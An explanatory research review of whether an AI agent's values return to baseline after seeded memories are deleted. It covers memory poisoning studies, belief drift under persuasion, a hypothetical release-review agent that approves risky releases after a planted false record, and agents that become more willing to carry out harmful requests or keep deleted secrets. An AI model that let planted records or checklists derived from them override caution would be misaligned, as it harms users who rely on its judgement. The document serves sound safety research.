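# Do an AI agent's values return to baseline when seeded memories are removed?

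## How agents remember, and what it means to seed and remove a memory

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action, such as searching a file, running a test, sending a message or approving a purchase. Many agents also keep written notes between jobs, and those notes can change what the agent does much later. To study how stable an agent's values are, researchers plant, or "seed", records in its memory and measure how much its choices change. The effect of removing those records is less obvious. The agent may return to its baseline, roughly the choices it would have made without the records, or they may still influence it through something it wrote or did before they were removed.

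### What an agent carries from one call to the next

The language model inside an agent is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. The model takes in text, called its context, produces more text, and keeps nothing afterwards. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its standard interface as stateless, so the developer sends the whole conversation again with every call. The developer can also insert replies that the model never gave. For the model, remembering something therefore means having text about it in the context.

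Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, put the arrangement in one line:

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here x is the task, M is the store of saved experience, M(x) is the part of the store that the agent retrieves for this task, π_θ is the model with weights θ, and y is the output. The weights don't change, so a stored record can affect the output only if it is retrieved as part of M(x) or has shaped something else that enters the context. The second route matters because M grows after each task, when the agents in this study condense what happened into a short "experience unit" and save it for later use.

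The store can be as simple as a folder. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the model view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions, and the interface adds an instruction to check that directory before doing anything else. Other systems search the store and retrieve the items that seem relevant. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested retrieved the top three items at each step, so a stored record could have no effect on a given task because it wasn't retrieved.

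A long job can exceed the maximum length of a model's context. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) describes the usual remedy, compaction, in which the system replaces the conversation so far with a summary and continues from there. The summary covers everything, including the model's own remarks, the results of its tool calls and any earlier summaries. It loses detail by design. It can also keep a conclusion but drop the reason for it, which complicates any later attempt to withdraw the reason.

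Agents can also save procedures, called skills. According to Agent Skills' *What are skills*, a skill is a folder with a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with scripts and templates. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description, and it reads the full instructions when a task matches. People write many of these skills, but some agents write their own from past work.

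*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, covers 435 works on agents with lasting state. They find that the field concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving such state than on repairing it or giving it up. They point out that nothing in a language-model agent prevents a deleted record from surviving in material the agent derived from it.

### A false record in a release-review agent

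Suppose a software company uses an agent to review releases. The agent sees each release's test results, open warnings and deadline, and can approve the release, delay it or ask for more tests. Experimenters add a false record to its memory that customers left after receiving warnings about known faults and stayed when releases were fast. The agent reads this record before each review and begins to favour speed over caution. After a week, it writes a summary of its work that includes the claim that quick releases keep customers, and saves a checklist for future reviews that ranks the shipping date above open warnings. It approves several releases that it would otherwise have held back, and the experimenters then delete the false record.

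The false record is a seeded memory, meaning a record that an experimenter places in an agent's memory to change how it behaves. The move towards speed may be a value change, meaning a consistent shift in what the agent favours when desirable aims conflict, seen in both the judgements it states and the actions it chooses.

The agent's values may not have changed at all. It may still aim to keep customers and have only picked up a false belief about how to do so. That would explain a shift limited to cases where customers are at stake, but it fits badly if the agent also approves, with little scrutiny, an internal payroll tool that no customer will see. Telling a changed belief from a changed value therefore requires test cases where the false belief is irrelevant, and checking what the agent does as well as what it says.

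### Stated beliefs and behaviour

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured a model's stated beliefs and its behaviour separately. They defined a stated belief as the model's answer when asked which of two positions it supports, such as saying that it supports veganism. Behaviour is its choice among actions that each imply a stance, such as booking a vegan restaurant. A second model judged which position each action reflected.

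The researchers asked the model a question or set it a task, had it do something that filled its context, then repeated the question or task. In some runs, the middle step was ten rounds of debate or persuasion with another model, about moral dilemmas and about whether to comply with risky requests. In others, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or did its own web research on them, before answering 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control and abortion. The percentages below are the share of cases in which the model's position shifted.

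| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

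Deliberate persuasion changed even more of GPT-5's stated beliefs, reaching 72.7% when the other model argued from facts. Reading shifted stated political views towards those of the material. Research shifted them much less (1.7% for GPT-5), probably because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries, while the reading condition supplied whole texts.

These are models from 2025, and the debate figures come partly from requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused, which left plenty of room for positions to change. The gap between the columns is more useful here than the size of any one number. Claude 4 Sonnet changed what it did more often than what it said, and GPT-5 did the reverse. Under persuasion, stated beliefs shifted in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing. An experimenter who removed a memory and then only asked the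 agent for its opinion could easily miss changes in its behaviour.

Geng and colleagues also ran a test closer to removal. For a smaller set of ten survey topics, they blanked the sentences closest in meaning to each topic before the model read the text. The shifts did not reliably shrink. With the 200 closest sentences gone, the figure for Grok 4 after conservative reading was still 90%. The shifts seem to come from the text as a whole. If seeded memories work the same way, an experimenter who spreads a theme across many records and then deletes the most explicit ones may see little change. But the model never read the blanked sentences, so the test cannot show whether a shift that has already happened would reverse.

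### Planted memories change what agents do

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the release-review case than the work on debates and books, because it uses memory records. Agents were given memories about a user's private life and then a professional task to which those memories were irrelevant. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. The correct setting for the validation step is "comprehensive", but an agent influenced by the memory would choose "quick".

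The benchmark has 105 scenarios, spread over five leanings (towards speed, thrift, simplicity, risk and autonomy) and seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each scenario runs with no memories, with biased memories, and with neutral memories that match the biased ones in format, length and detail but have no particular leaning. The neutral condition controls for the possibility that any added text might disturb a tool call.

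For each scenario the researchers listed the settings where a bad value would do harm. The degradation rate is the share of those settings that flip from their no-memory value to a worse one. If r_b is the rate with biased memories and r_n the rate with neutral ones, the excess degradation is

Δ = r_b − r_n

When the memories were placed directly in the context, r_b ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 across eight models, while r_n ranged from 0.05 to 0.12. The excess Δ ranged from 0.33 to 0.78.

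Shared vocabulary explains some of this, since a memory about "quick" reading can prime a setting named "quick". To test this, Dabas and colleagues swapped in memories from other scenarios that had the same leaning but shared no words with the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its excess, and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut its biased rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral rate of 0.07.

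The study also examined the internal activity of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers compared its activity under an explicit order to favour, say, speed with its activity under the opposite order, and took the difference as a direction. Biased memories pushed the model along that same direction. When the researchers pushed the other way, the correct setting returned in 49 of 66 drifted calls. So a story about a user's habits acts rather like a standing order. Removing the story from the prompt should end its direct influence, but a copy may remain elsewhere. When the researchers ran the memories through three common memory systems, the systems often dropped the personal context on saving and kept the preference as a general rule, so the saved copy was less specific than the original.

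These shifts resemble value changes in that the agent trades safety for speed in fields where the memory is irrelevant, which is the payroll-tool pattern. But the preferences belong to the user, and the agent may only be trying too hard to serve that user. Each trial was also a single tool call, in a scenario that the researchers had refined over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. The figures therefore show how far planted memories can move an action, not how often they do so in practice. The researchers also did not remove the memories after the agent had worked with them.

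### Deleting, retracting and contradicting

The experimenters in the release example could also undo their work by deletion, retraction or contradiction. Deletion removes the record from storage, so the agent no longer reads it. Retraction leaves the record readable but adds a statement that it is false or withdrawn, such as "the customer data in this note were invented." Contradiction also leaves the record readable but adds evidence for the opposite, such as a later survey in which customers who received warnings were the most loyal.

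A sensible agent should respond differently to retraction, contradiction and deletion. After a retraction, it should choose as if it had never seen the record, because the record no longer supports anything. After a contradiction, it has two conflicting reports, and its choice should depend on how good each one is. There is no particular reason for that choice to match the baseline, and it could well be more cautious. Deletion removes the record most cleanly, but it doesn't tell the agent that the record was false. When the agent comes across its own checklist, which ranks the shipping date above open warnings, it has no way of knowing that the grounds for that ranking were false.

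*HabitusMem* (2026), which presents a memory system that tracks changing user preferences, gives an example of why it can help to mark a memory as withdrawn instead of deleting it. A user had withdrawn a preference, and the possible answers differed only in whether they relied on it. The system kept the preference but marked it as withdrawn, and the agent recognised it in three different wordings and avoided it. If the entry had been deleted, the agent would have had nothing to recognise the preference by. This is a single example about a user's tastes, but the same logic applies to the checklist. The drawback is that a retracted record is still text in the context, and the model may keep responding to it.

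### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, no known study runs the whole release-review sequence for values. Several come near.

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a user press a dubious claim or opinion on an agent, then opened a fresh chat in which the agent had only its own notes. Its later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when it had saved the claim and in 35.6% when it had not. Saved claims also affected answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers compared ways of correcting the claim on one model. With the agent framework Hermes-Agent, retracting the claim in conversation lowered the failure rate on same-subject questions from 36.3% to 33.6%, and asking the agent to fix its notes lowered it to 30.3%. However, the corrections came right after the first chat, before the agent had done further work with what it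 had saved.

Removal worked well in a safety study by Zhao and colleagues. Their agents stored experience from harmless tasks and then became more likely to carry out harmful ones. The share of harmful web requests that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length, the share was 38%. But they had removed all of the retrieved experience, so no summary or checklist remained in the context that could maintain the effect. *Layered Mutability* (2026) goes further and clears the memory completely, so the model's input is identical to the control's and the difference is zero by construction.

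Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately and list how long they last as an open question. The ordinary case remains untested, in which an agent works for some time with a record that bears on its values, then loses the record but keeps everything it made from it.

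## What counts as a return to baseline, and when deletion guarantees it

After deleting the false record about customers, the experimenters need a baseline to compare the release-review agent with. They could use the agent as it was a week earlier, before they planted the record. They could also use a never-seeded control, an agent that did the same week of work and differs only in never having received the record. The two comparisons can give different answers because a working agent would have changed over the week anyway.

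### The earlier agent and the never-seeded control

During the week the agent may have learned that one test suite fails at random, and that the payments team's "minor" warnings tend to be serious. Neither lesson came from the false record. If the experimenters wipe the whole memory, they restore the earlier agent exactly, but they also destroy those lessons, which the never-seeded control would still have.

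How much an agent loses in a wipe depends on how much it had learned. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran agents through 97 banking tasks, four times each. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and saved a rule for next time. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 39.7% of attempts with this memory and 24.8% without it. The model's weights were frozen, so a wipe would remove the whole gain. However, repeating the same tasks favours memory, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

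If a test checks only whether the unwanted information is gone, a system that erases everything gets full marks. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, built a benchmark to avoid this. Its 50 long synthetic dialogues contain a total of 135 user requests to forget something. Each dialogue has a twin in which small talk replaces the requests, and a memory system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the twin. It must also keep unrelated facts, learn similar new ones and resist attempts to extract the old one. No system met all the conditions for more than 1.5% of requests. LangMem, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 37.9% on forgetting but answered only 20.0% of the questions about facts it had not been asked to forget. Some of this was poor storage, since it had recalled only about half of the target facts in the twin dialogues.

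A wipe could be just as misleading in a test of values, because the wiped release agent might delay the same share of releases as the control but delay the wrong ones.

Running the control at the same time also accounts for changes unrelated to memory. Most experimenters use a model through a provider's API, and the provider can change what runs under a fixed model name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 API endpoints for more than four months and tracked the probabilities of the first piece of text in the reply. They found nine likely changes at the provider Fireworks in a combined 4.1 years of tracking, and seven at Nebius in 8.2 years. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. At Fireworks' rate, and if changes come at random, a three-month experiment has roughly a 40% chance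 of encountering one. An experimenter who relied on last quarter's measurements could mistake such a change for residue, the difference from the never-seeded control that remains after removal.

### The counterfactual definition

Data-protection law raises a similar problem, since a company may have to erase what a user shared with it. In *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) proposed a standard they call "leave-no-trace". They compare a real world, in which a user gives the company data and later has it deleted, with an ideal world in which that user never communicates with the company. Deletion succeeds if the company's memory and its communications with everyone else have the same, or very nearly the same, probability distribution in both worlds. The company therefore also has to remove whatever it computed from the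 data, which on their reading is more than European law requires.

This standard is stricter than necessary for a question about values. A log entry showing that record 114 once existed would violate it, even if the agent never reads the log. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (2022) weakens the definition by dropping the privacy requirement. A data structure can meet the weaker definition if its stored form doesn't reveal the order of past operations. Agent memory is far from meeting that condition, because each summary depends on what was in the store when the agent wrote it.

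Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, adapted the idea to running agents. Let R_T be the agent's full state after T steps, z the item to forget, and R_T^(−z) the state that the agent would have reached if z had never appeared. A forgetting operation U is exact if

U(R_T, z) = R_T^(−z)

When the model samples its outputs at random, the distribution of the agent's future behaviour must be within a small distance ε of the distribution for an agent that never observed z. This behavioural requirement suits a study of values because two agents can have differently worded notes and still make similar choices.

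The definition doesn't specify what the never-seeded agent, the control, observes. Yao and colleagues remove only z and keep everything else the agent observed fixed. For the release agent, that would mean showing the control the same customer complaints, including complaints about releases that the control would have held back. Alternatively, the control could act for itself all week and see the results of its own decisions. That seems closer to what most people mean when they ask what the agent would be like if nobody had planted the record. But one control's week could go unusually well or badly by luck, so experimenters would need many runs. They need fewer with a fixed history, but they learn only how the record affected the agent's own processing.

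### Residue and the hysteresis ratio

Let c_N be the share of test cases in which the never-seeded control chooses caution, c_S the share for the seeded agent while the record is in place, and c_D the share after deletion. Then

shift = c_N − c_S

residue = c_N − c_D

H = residue / shift = (c_N − c_D) / (c_N − c_S)

H is the hysteresis ratio, named after the physics term for an effect that outlasts its cause. It is 0 if the agent returns fully to the control's level and 1 if deletion changes nothing. It falls below 0 if the agent ends up more cautious than the control, and it exceeds 1 if the agent keeps drifting towards speed after deletion. *Layered Mutability* uses a similar ratio in its self-description experiments, but its control had accumulated no memory, so that ratio measures distance from the agent before it accumulated memory.

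Suppose the control chooses caution in 80% of cases, the seeded agent in 50%, and the agent after deletion in 71%. The shift is 30 points and the residue is 9 points, so H is 9/30, or 0.30, and deletion has undone 70% of the shift. Now suppose the agent chose caution in 70% of cases before the week began, and a week of ordinary work would have raised that to the control's 80%. At 71%, the agent looks fully recovered if we compare it with its earlier self, but it is still 9 points below the control.

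With 200 independent trials for each agent, the standard error of the residue is

√(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.71 × 0.29/200) ≈ 0.043

so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 17 points. The interval for H is about 0.04 to 0.56, since the shift is uncertain too. The experimenters could say that deletion probably left something behind, but not much about how large it was. To know the residue to within 3 points either way, they would need about 1,560 trials for each agent.

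Trials are often less independent than they look. Twenty runs of each of ten scenarios make 200 trials, but runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 200 trials carry about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the interval includes zero. *Layered Mutability* widened its intervals by a factor of 1.59 to allow for this kind of clustering. Giving every agent the same scenarios and comparing them scenario by scenario can recover some of the lost precision.

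The ratio is also unreliable when the shift is small. With a shift of 5 points, an error of a few points in the residue could move H from 0 to well over 0.5. It makes sense to report the residue first and give the ratio only where the shift is clear.

The control's rate has to be measured. Yao and colleagues had an agent choose between two nearly equivalent providers after a user had withdrawn an objection to one of them. An agent that had never heard the objection avoided that provider in 32% of trials. The exposed agent still avoided it in every trial after the stored objection was deleted. The residue was therefore 68 percentage points. Assuming that the control would split its choices evenly would have put the residue at 50.

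Averages can also hide a residue. If the agent has become more careful with customer releases and less careful with internal tools by the same amount, c_D equals c_N and the formula gives zero. The counterfactual definition requires the agents to match in each kind of situation, so the experimenters should compare them in each kind separately.

### The argument for full reversal

For the kind of agent described so far, there is a good argument that deletion must work completely:

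1. The seeded record did not change the model's weights.
2. The probabilities of the model's outputs depend only on its weights, its input and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random its choices are.
3. After deletion, the agent receives the input that the never-seeded agent would receive.

Therefore, after deletion, the agent behaves as the never-seeded agent would.

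If the premises hold, H is 0 for any record, however persuasive it was and however long the agent relied on it, because its influence can't persist anywhere else. If a premise fails, deletion may still return the agent to baseline, since different inputs can lead to the same choices, but this is no longer guaranteed and someone has to measure whether it happened.

### Do the weights stay the same?

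An agent's values usually return to baseline when seeded memories are removed, but *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) tests a system that stores memories in weights instead of the context. Each night, the system extracts facts from the day's conversations, generates practice conversations about each fact, and trains a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the model) on those practice conversations. This preserved 80.4% of the knowledge in the paper's test, compared with 36.8% after three rounds of compaction.

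If the release agent worked this way, the claim that quick releases keep customers could be in the adapter by the next morning. Deleting the record would then leave the claim in the adapter. The method is attractive because it retains information better, but this would also make the claim harder to remove.

*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent whose weights change even during a task. It draws each action from

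π_(θ₀ + Δ_t)

where θ₀ is the base model and Δ_t is the adapter at step t. With Δ_t set to 0 throughout, this is an ordinary agent that has only text memory. The argument for reversal needs Δ_t to be the same in the exposed agent and the control. The experimenters could arrange that by discarding the adapter, but they would lose everything else it had learned, as with a full wipe. A developer who trains the next model on the agent's records creates the same problem more slowly.

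### Does the same input give the same probabilities?

At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the same input should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 such completions of a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. The texts differed because a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which affects how the sum is rounded. When the researchers kept the order the same regardless of the number of requests, all 1,000 completions matched.

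The fix slows the server. In the same tests, a job took 26 seconds with standard code and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. *LLM-42* (2026) cites such slowdowns as a likely reason operators use deterministic serving mainly for debugging and verification.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates another source of variation, the prefix cache. Servers save intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt starts the same way. This saves a lot of computation for an agent, which resends its whole history at each step. The study ran 80 tool-use episodes at temperature 0, one request at a time. Repeated runs without reuse matched in every token. With reuse, 36% to 91% of episodes took a different path from those runs, depending on the model, the server software and the numerical format of the weights. The cache's contents depend on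 what the server processed earlier, which isn't part of the request.

Strictly speaking, the premise is false for most deployed models, because their output also depends on the server's load and cache. For a study of values this is mostly noise, since there is no obvious reason why rounding errors would shift a model towards speed over caution. In the prefix-cache study, some answers to school mathematics problems changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy. Such noise makes a residue harder to measure but does not bias the measurement. Experimenters can estimate the noise by comparing two runs of the never-seeded control, as Yao and colleagues did in their tests with random sampling. A residue smaller than the difference between those runs is little evidence that the seeded memories had a lasting effect.

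While a session is still running, though, the cache can retain content from a deleted record. The server computed the cached results for later text while the record was still in the context, so those results can contain information from it. When Yao and colleagues removed only the record's own portion of the cache, the deleted information still came out in 13% to 93% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks. Recomputing the cache from the edited text avoids this, as does starting a new session from clean memory.

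### Does the agent receive the control's input?

The argument that deletion guarantees a return to baseline usually fails here, because the release agent can still retrieve its summary and checklist, which the never-seeded control would not have.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *AfterDeleteBench* using a secret code. They gave one agent the code and then deleted the record, while a matched agent never received it. When memory consisted only of separate raw records, deletion left nothing to recover, as the argument predicts. When the system had also copied the records into a summary before the deletion, a single direct question recovered the code in about two-thirds of cases, and never from the matched agents. A secret code is much simpler than a value, and the summary was a word-for-word copy, so the figure doesn't carry over to the release agent. But the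 difference between the two kinds of memory shows how much the effect of deletion depends on whether the agent's remaining input matches the control's.

The seeded agent can also differ from the control because of what it lacks. During the week, the control would have asked for more tests on releases that the seeded agent approved, and recorded the results. The seeded agent has no such notes, and deletion can't supply them. Yao and colleagues tried deleting an item together with everything derived from it. The item no longer leaked, but the agent's actions still differed from the control's by an average of 0.22 on their distance measure, compared with 0.37 when they deleted nothing. The agent lacked the control's own plans and summaries.

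Deletion guarantees a return to the control in only a few cases. One is when the agent never retrieved the record. Another is when the agent retrieved it but saved nothing afterwards, did nothing whose results it will later see, and starts a new session with the same weights. An agent that answers questions from a store that only people can edit may come close to meeting these conditions, but an agent that keeps its own notes rarely will.

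### When the design forces a zero

Clearing all memory and restoring the original instructions gives the agent the same input as a control whose memory is also empty, so any remaining difference between them must come from sampling or serving noise. One decision rule in the follow-up study planned in *Layered Mutability* would therefore pass automatically. The deciding comparison is instead between agents with the same instructions, some that still have the accumulated memory and some that don't.

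When deletion guarantees a return to baseline, finding no difference from baseline is not evidence about the model's values. The result would be the same whether the deleted record held false customer data or a train timetable, and whether the model follows any suggestion or resists nearly all of them. The test is still useful for checking the setup, since a clear difference would point to a file that the wipe missed.

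With frozen weights, the model itself never changed, so the zero also wouldn't mean that the agent's values had moved and then come back. The agent tended to choose caution when it read one text and speed when it read another, and it still has both tendencies after the wipe. If the experimenters put the record back, the agent would presumably favour speed again.

An informative test has to leave the agent something to respond to. If a test deletes the record but keeps the checklist, the agent might follow the checklist, or it might notice that nothing supports ranking the shipping date above open warnings. The outcome depends on the model and doesn't follow from the premises above. Neither does the outcome of a retraction or a contradiction, because the agent's input then differs from the control's.

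## What deletion leaves behind in summaries, notes, plans and skills

After the experimenters delete the false record, the release agent still has everything it wrote under that record's influence. How much of the agent's shift towards speed remains depends on what that writing contains and whether the agent rereads it.

### From one record to a skill

The claim about customers could pass through the agent's memory like this:

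| Stored item | Text | What it keeps from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded record | "Customers left after warnings about known faults and stayed when releases were fast." | Everything |
| Summary | "Reviewed four releases. Quick releases keep customers." | The claim, in other words |
| Rule | "When in doubt, put the shipping date ahead of open warnings." | The preference, without its reason |
| Plan | "Approve Thursday's release and move the extra tests to next month." | A decision that follows from the rule |
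| Skill | A review checklist with the shipping date as its first item | A procedure for all later reviews |

Each item draws on the one above it. The rule no longer mentions customers, and anyone who found the skill a month later could take it for company policy. The text also gains authority at each step. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that content that is harmless as passing context can become critical as part of a workflow rule or a skill. The agent can weigh a report about customers against other evidence, but it uses a checklist to avoid reconsidering every question.

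A command to delete the record removes only the item in the first row of the table. It removes the items in the other rows only if the memory system has recorded which items came from which and uses that information. Yao and colleagues found that all the agent memory systems they reviewed could delete a stored record, but none removed what a running session had derived from it. Xie and colleagues note that some systems also store the same information several times from the start, as raw conversation, extracted facts and compressed notes.

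Consumer assistants have similar gaps. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) examined what users could delete in three assistants. ChatGPT users could delete a whole conversation or an entry in the saved memories, but not a single message. Copilot mentioned a fact again after the user had removed it from the saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it, because the fact was still in the chat history. Gemini users could delete single messages, but the assistant's later replies remained. In one example conversation, a user mentioned living in Paris. After the user's message and the reply acknowledging it were deleted, a reader could still infer the city from two later replies.

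A short context doesn't prevent this. Ohrimenko repeated the conversation with a model whose context held only the last five messages. The model used the message about Paris to answer one question, then used that answer to help with another after the original message had left its context. Ohrimenko therefore treats a reply as dependent on a message if the message was in the context when the model wrote the reply, or if a chain of such replies connects them.

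*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) applied a rule of this kind to a larger memory. A small model read 128 sessions of long conversations, 2,795 turns in all. For each session, it retrieved three earlier memories, then wrote a summary and up to eight facts. It produced 967 derived memories, and the average turn could have influenced 58.2 of them. Most of that spread came from retrieval, since the average would have been 7.6 if each memory had depended only on its own session.

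How far a turn can spread depends on how much the model reads when it writes. If f turns lie behind a memory, and a user withdraws each turn with probability p, the chance that none of the memory's sources is withdrawn is about

(1 − p)^f

With p at 1%, this is 96% for a memory written from four turns and 28% for one written from 126 turns, the average for session summaries in two of the conversations. A release agent that writes its weekly summary from all its earlier notes resembles the second case, and nearly everything it has written could have been influenced by the false record.

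Most of those 58 memories probably contain nothing from the turn in question, because the rule counts everything the model could have used. To see what it did use, Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets, such as door codes. Derived memories contained the exact secret in 14 cases and its topic in 22. A larger model, run on more conversations, copied 60 of 71 secrets exactly. Better note-taking may therefore make the content of a deleted record more likely to survive, although both models were small by current standards.

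Some leftovers matter for privacy but not for behaviour. Ameur and colleagues also tested the open-source memory system mem0 by searching for memories about each secret and deleting every match. Afterwards, no live memory contained the secrets, but the database files still did, partly because mem0 saves the text of deleted memories in a history table. Someone who stole the files could read that table, but it can't affect the agent's choices because the agent doesn't read it.

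A record can leave a copy, a paraphrase or an influence in the texts that the agent does read. A copy repeats the record's words, so a text search will find it. A paraphrase, such as "quick releases keep customers", states the same claim differently, so finding it takes someone who understands the claim or a question that elicits it. An influence can remain even when the text contains no version of the claim. For example, the checklist doesn't mention customers, but the agent would have written it differently without the record. The only way to detect this is to compare the agent's choices with those of the never-seeded control. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, draws a similar distinction and notes that plans and skills can depend on an observation without keeping its wording.

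### Copies and separated parts

AfterDeleteBench, the secret-code test by Saleh and colleagues, has two sets of 200 invented user profiles. The second set uses unfamiliar vocabulary and types of code. When the researchers deleted the record but kept the summary, exposed agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact code for 68% of profiles in the first set and 64% in the second, while never-exposed agents gave it for none.

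The figure of about two thirds is an average over very different cases. In a quarter of the profiles, the code was split across several records, and no agent recovered it. In the other three quarters, a complete copy survived in the summary, and recovery ranged from 72% to 100%, depending on how the records presented the code.

Models can put parts together, despite the failures with split codes. In a second experiment, the memory held a region, a word and a number in separate records, along with a rule for combining them into a code, but not the complete code. Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3 models reconstructed it exactly in 62% to 99% of cases. When the researchers left out the number, no model produced the full code, but in most cases they still gave the region and the word. Unlike a door code, which is useless without its last digits, a preference for speed could survive the loss of much more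 detail, because the agent only needs the general direction.

Saleh and colleagues then removed every summary that listed the deleted record as a source, and rebuilt it from the remaining records, if any. Recovery fell to zero in every setting they tested. The memory system made each summary by a fixed rule and recorded all of its sources, so this is the best case for such a clean-up. An agent that writes its own notes keeps less reliable records of its sources. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, compared 400 memories with the passages that the writing model had cited. Some memories seemed to lack support, but a wider search of the earlier conversation found support for nearly 60% of these. The search can't prove which passages the model used, but if the citations are this incomplete, a clean-up that follows them could easily miss a memory derived from the deleted record.

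Agents can also add to the residue after a deletion. Saleh and colleagues let some agents that had recovered a code save it to memory again. Among the Qwen agents that had recovered it in the first set of profiles, 76 out of 76 then gave it in a new session, compared with 64 out of 76 without the new entry. Mistral and Phi-3 showed no consistent gain. The release agent could similarly add to the residue each time it follows its checklist and writes a note about the review, because the note also favours speed.

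The benchmark also shows how easily a test can miss residue. With one answer format, the scoring program gave Mistral and Phi-3 zero for recovery because it checked a different field from the one that held the code. In the first set of profiles, Mistral's replies contained the code in 77 of 104 cases and Phi-3's in 78.

AfterDeleteBench has no condition in which the exposed agent keeps its record, so the results give a residue but not a hysteresis ratio. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included such a condition in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. They planted random strings in 50 conversation histories and tried to extract them before and after deletion. Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of strings that an agent still reproduces after deletion. They calculated it separately for original messages and for summaries, and reported the higher score.

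When memory held only original messages, Gemma 3 12B reproduced 79% of the strings before deletion and none afterwards. When memory held lists of key facts extracted from the messages, it reproduced 21% both before and after the original was deleted. There were billions of possible strings, so an agent that had never seen them would score essentially zero. The hysteresis ratio is therefore 0 for original messages and 1 for key facts. Summarising removed most of the strings, but deleting the original had no effect on the rest. GPT-4o-mini gave a similar result with key facts, still reproducing 22% after deletion.

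The score fell to zero when the researchers also rewrote the summaries from cleaned text, dropped the affected entries or replaced the string with a redaction mark. However, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* reports residues of 0.11 and 0.10 for rewriting in what appears to be the same study, so rewriting may be less dependable than removal.

Tests with random strings probably underestimate how much of a seeded value a summary would keep, because a value such as "Customers prefer speed" can be reworded, unlike a random string. In a larger part of the study, with 500 histories, summarising at the strongest compression reduced Gemma's recall of details that depend on exact wording from about 0.40 to 0.32, but barely changed its recall of facts that can be reworded.

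### Records that support the claim anyway

Sometimes an agent can work out a deleted claim from records that never depended on it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 secrets in fifteen conversations that averaged 2,893 turns. Each secret had a direct disclosure and a set of ordinary records that together implied it. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and dinner plans might name the owner's spouse. The researchers deleted the disclosure and everything derived from it.

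They then asked about the secret in two ways, first letting the system search its own memory, as it would in normal use, and then giving the same model all the surviving records from the trail. In the simplest system, which stores each message word for word, the model answered correctly 57–60% of the time with the normal search and 96–99% of the time with all the surviving records. After the researchers had a model choose ten more messages to delete, accuracy with the normal search fell to 8–11%, so the assistant seemed to have forgotten nearly everything. But the model still answered correctly 41–46% of the time when given all the records that remained.

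This is not residue by the counterfactual definition, because a control that never received the disclosure would have the same contract, filing and dinner plans, and could draw the same conclusion. The release agent is a harder case because it produced some of its evidence itself. Suppose its notes list ten releases that it approved despite open warnings, with no complaints from customers. The list supports speed over caution, but the control would have held some of those releases back, so its list would differ. The seeded agent's notes may not mention the false record, and reading them won't reveal which entries are there because of it.

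An agent might match the control, and so seem to have returned to baseline, only because its search didn't find the surviving checklist for those cases. The search could still find it when a task is worded differently. Experimenters can check for this by testing the agent once with its normal search, to measure its behaviour in ordinary use, and once with all its surviving notes in the context, to measure how they could still affect its behaviour.

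### Deletion during a running session

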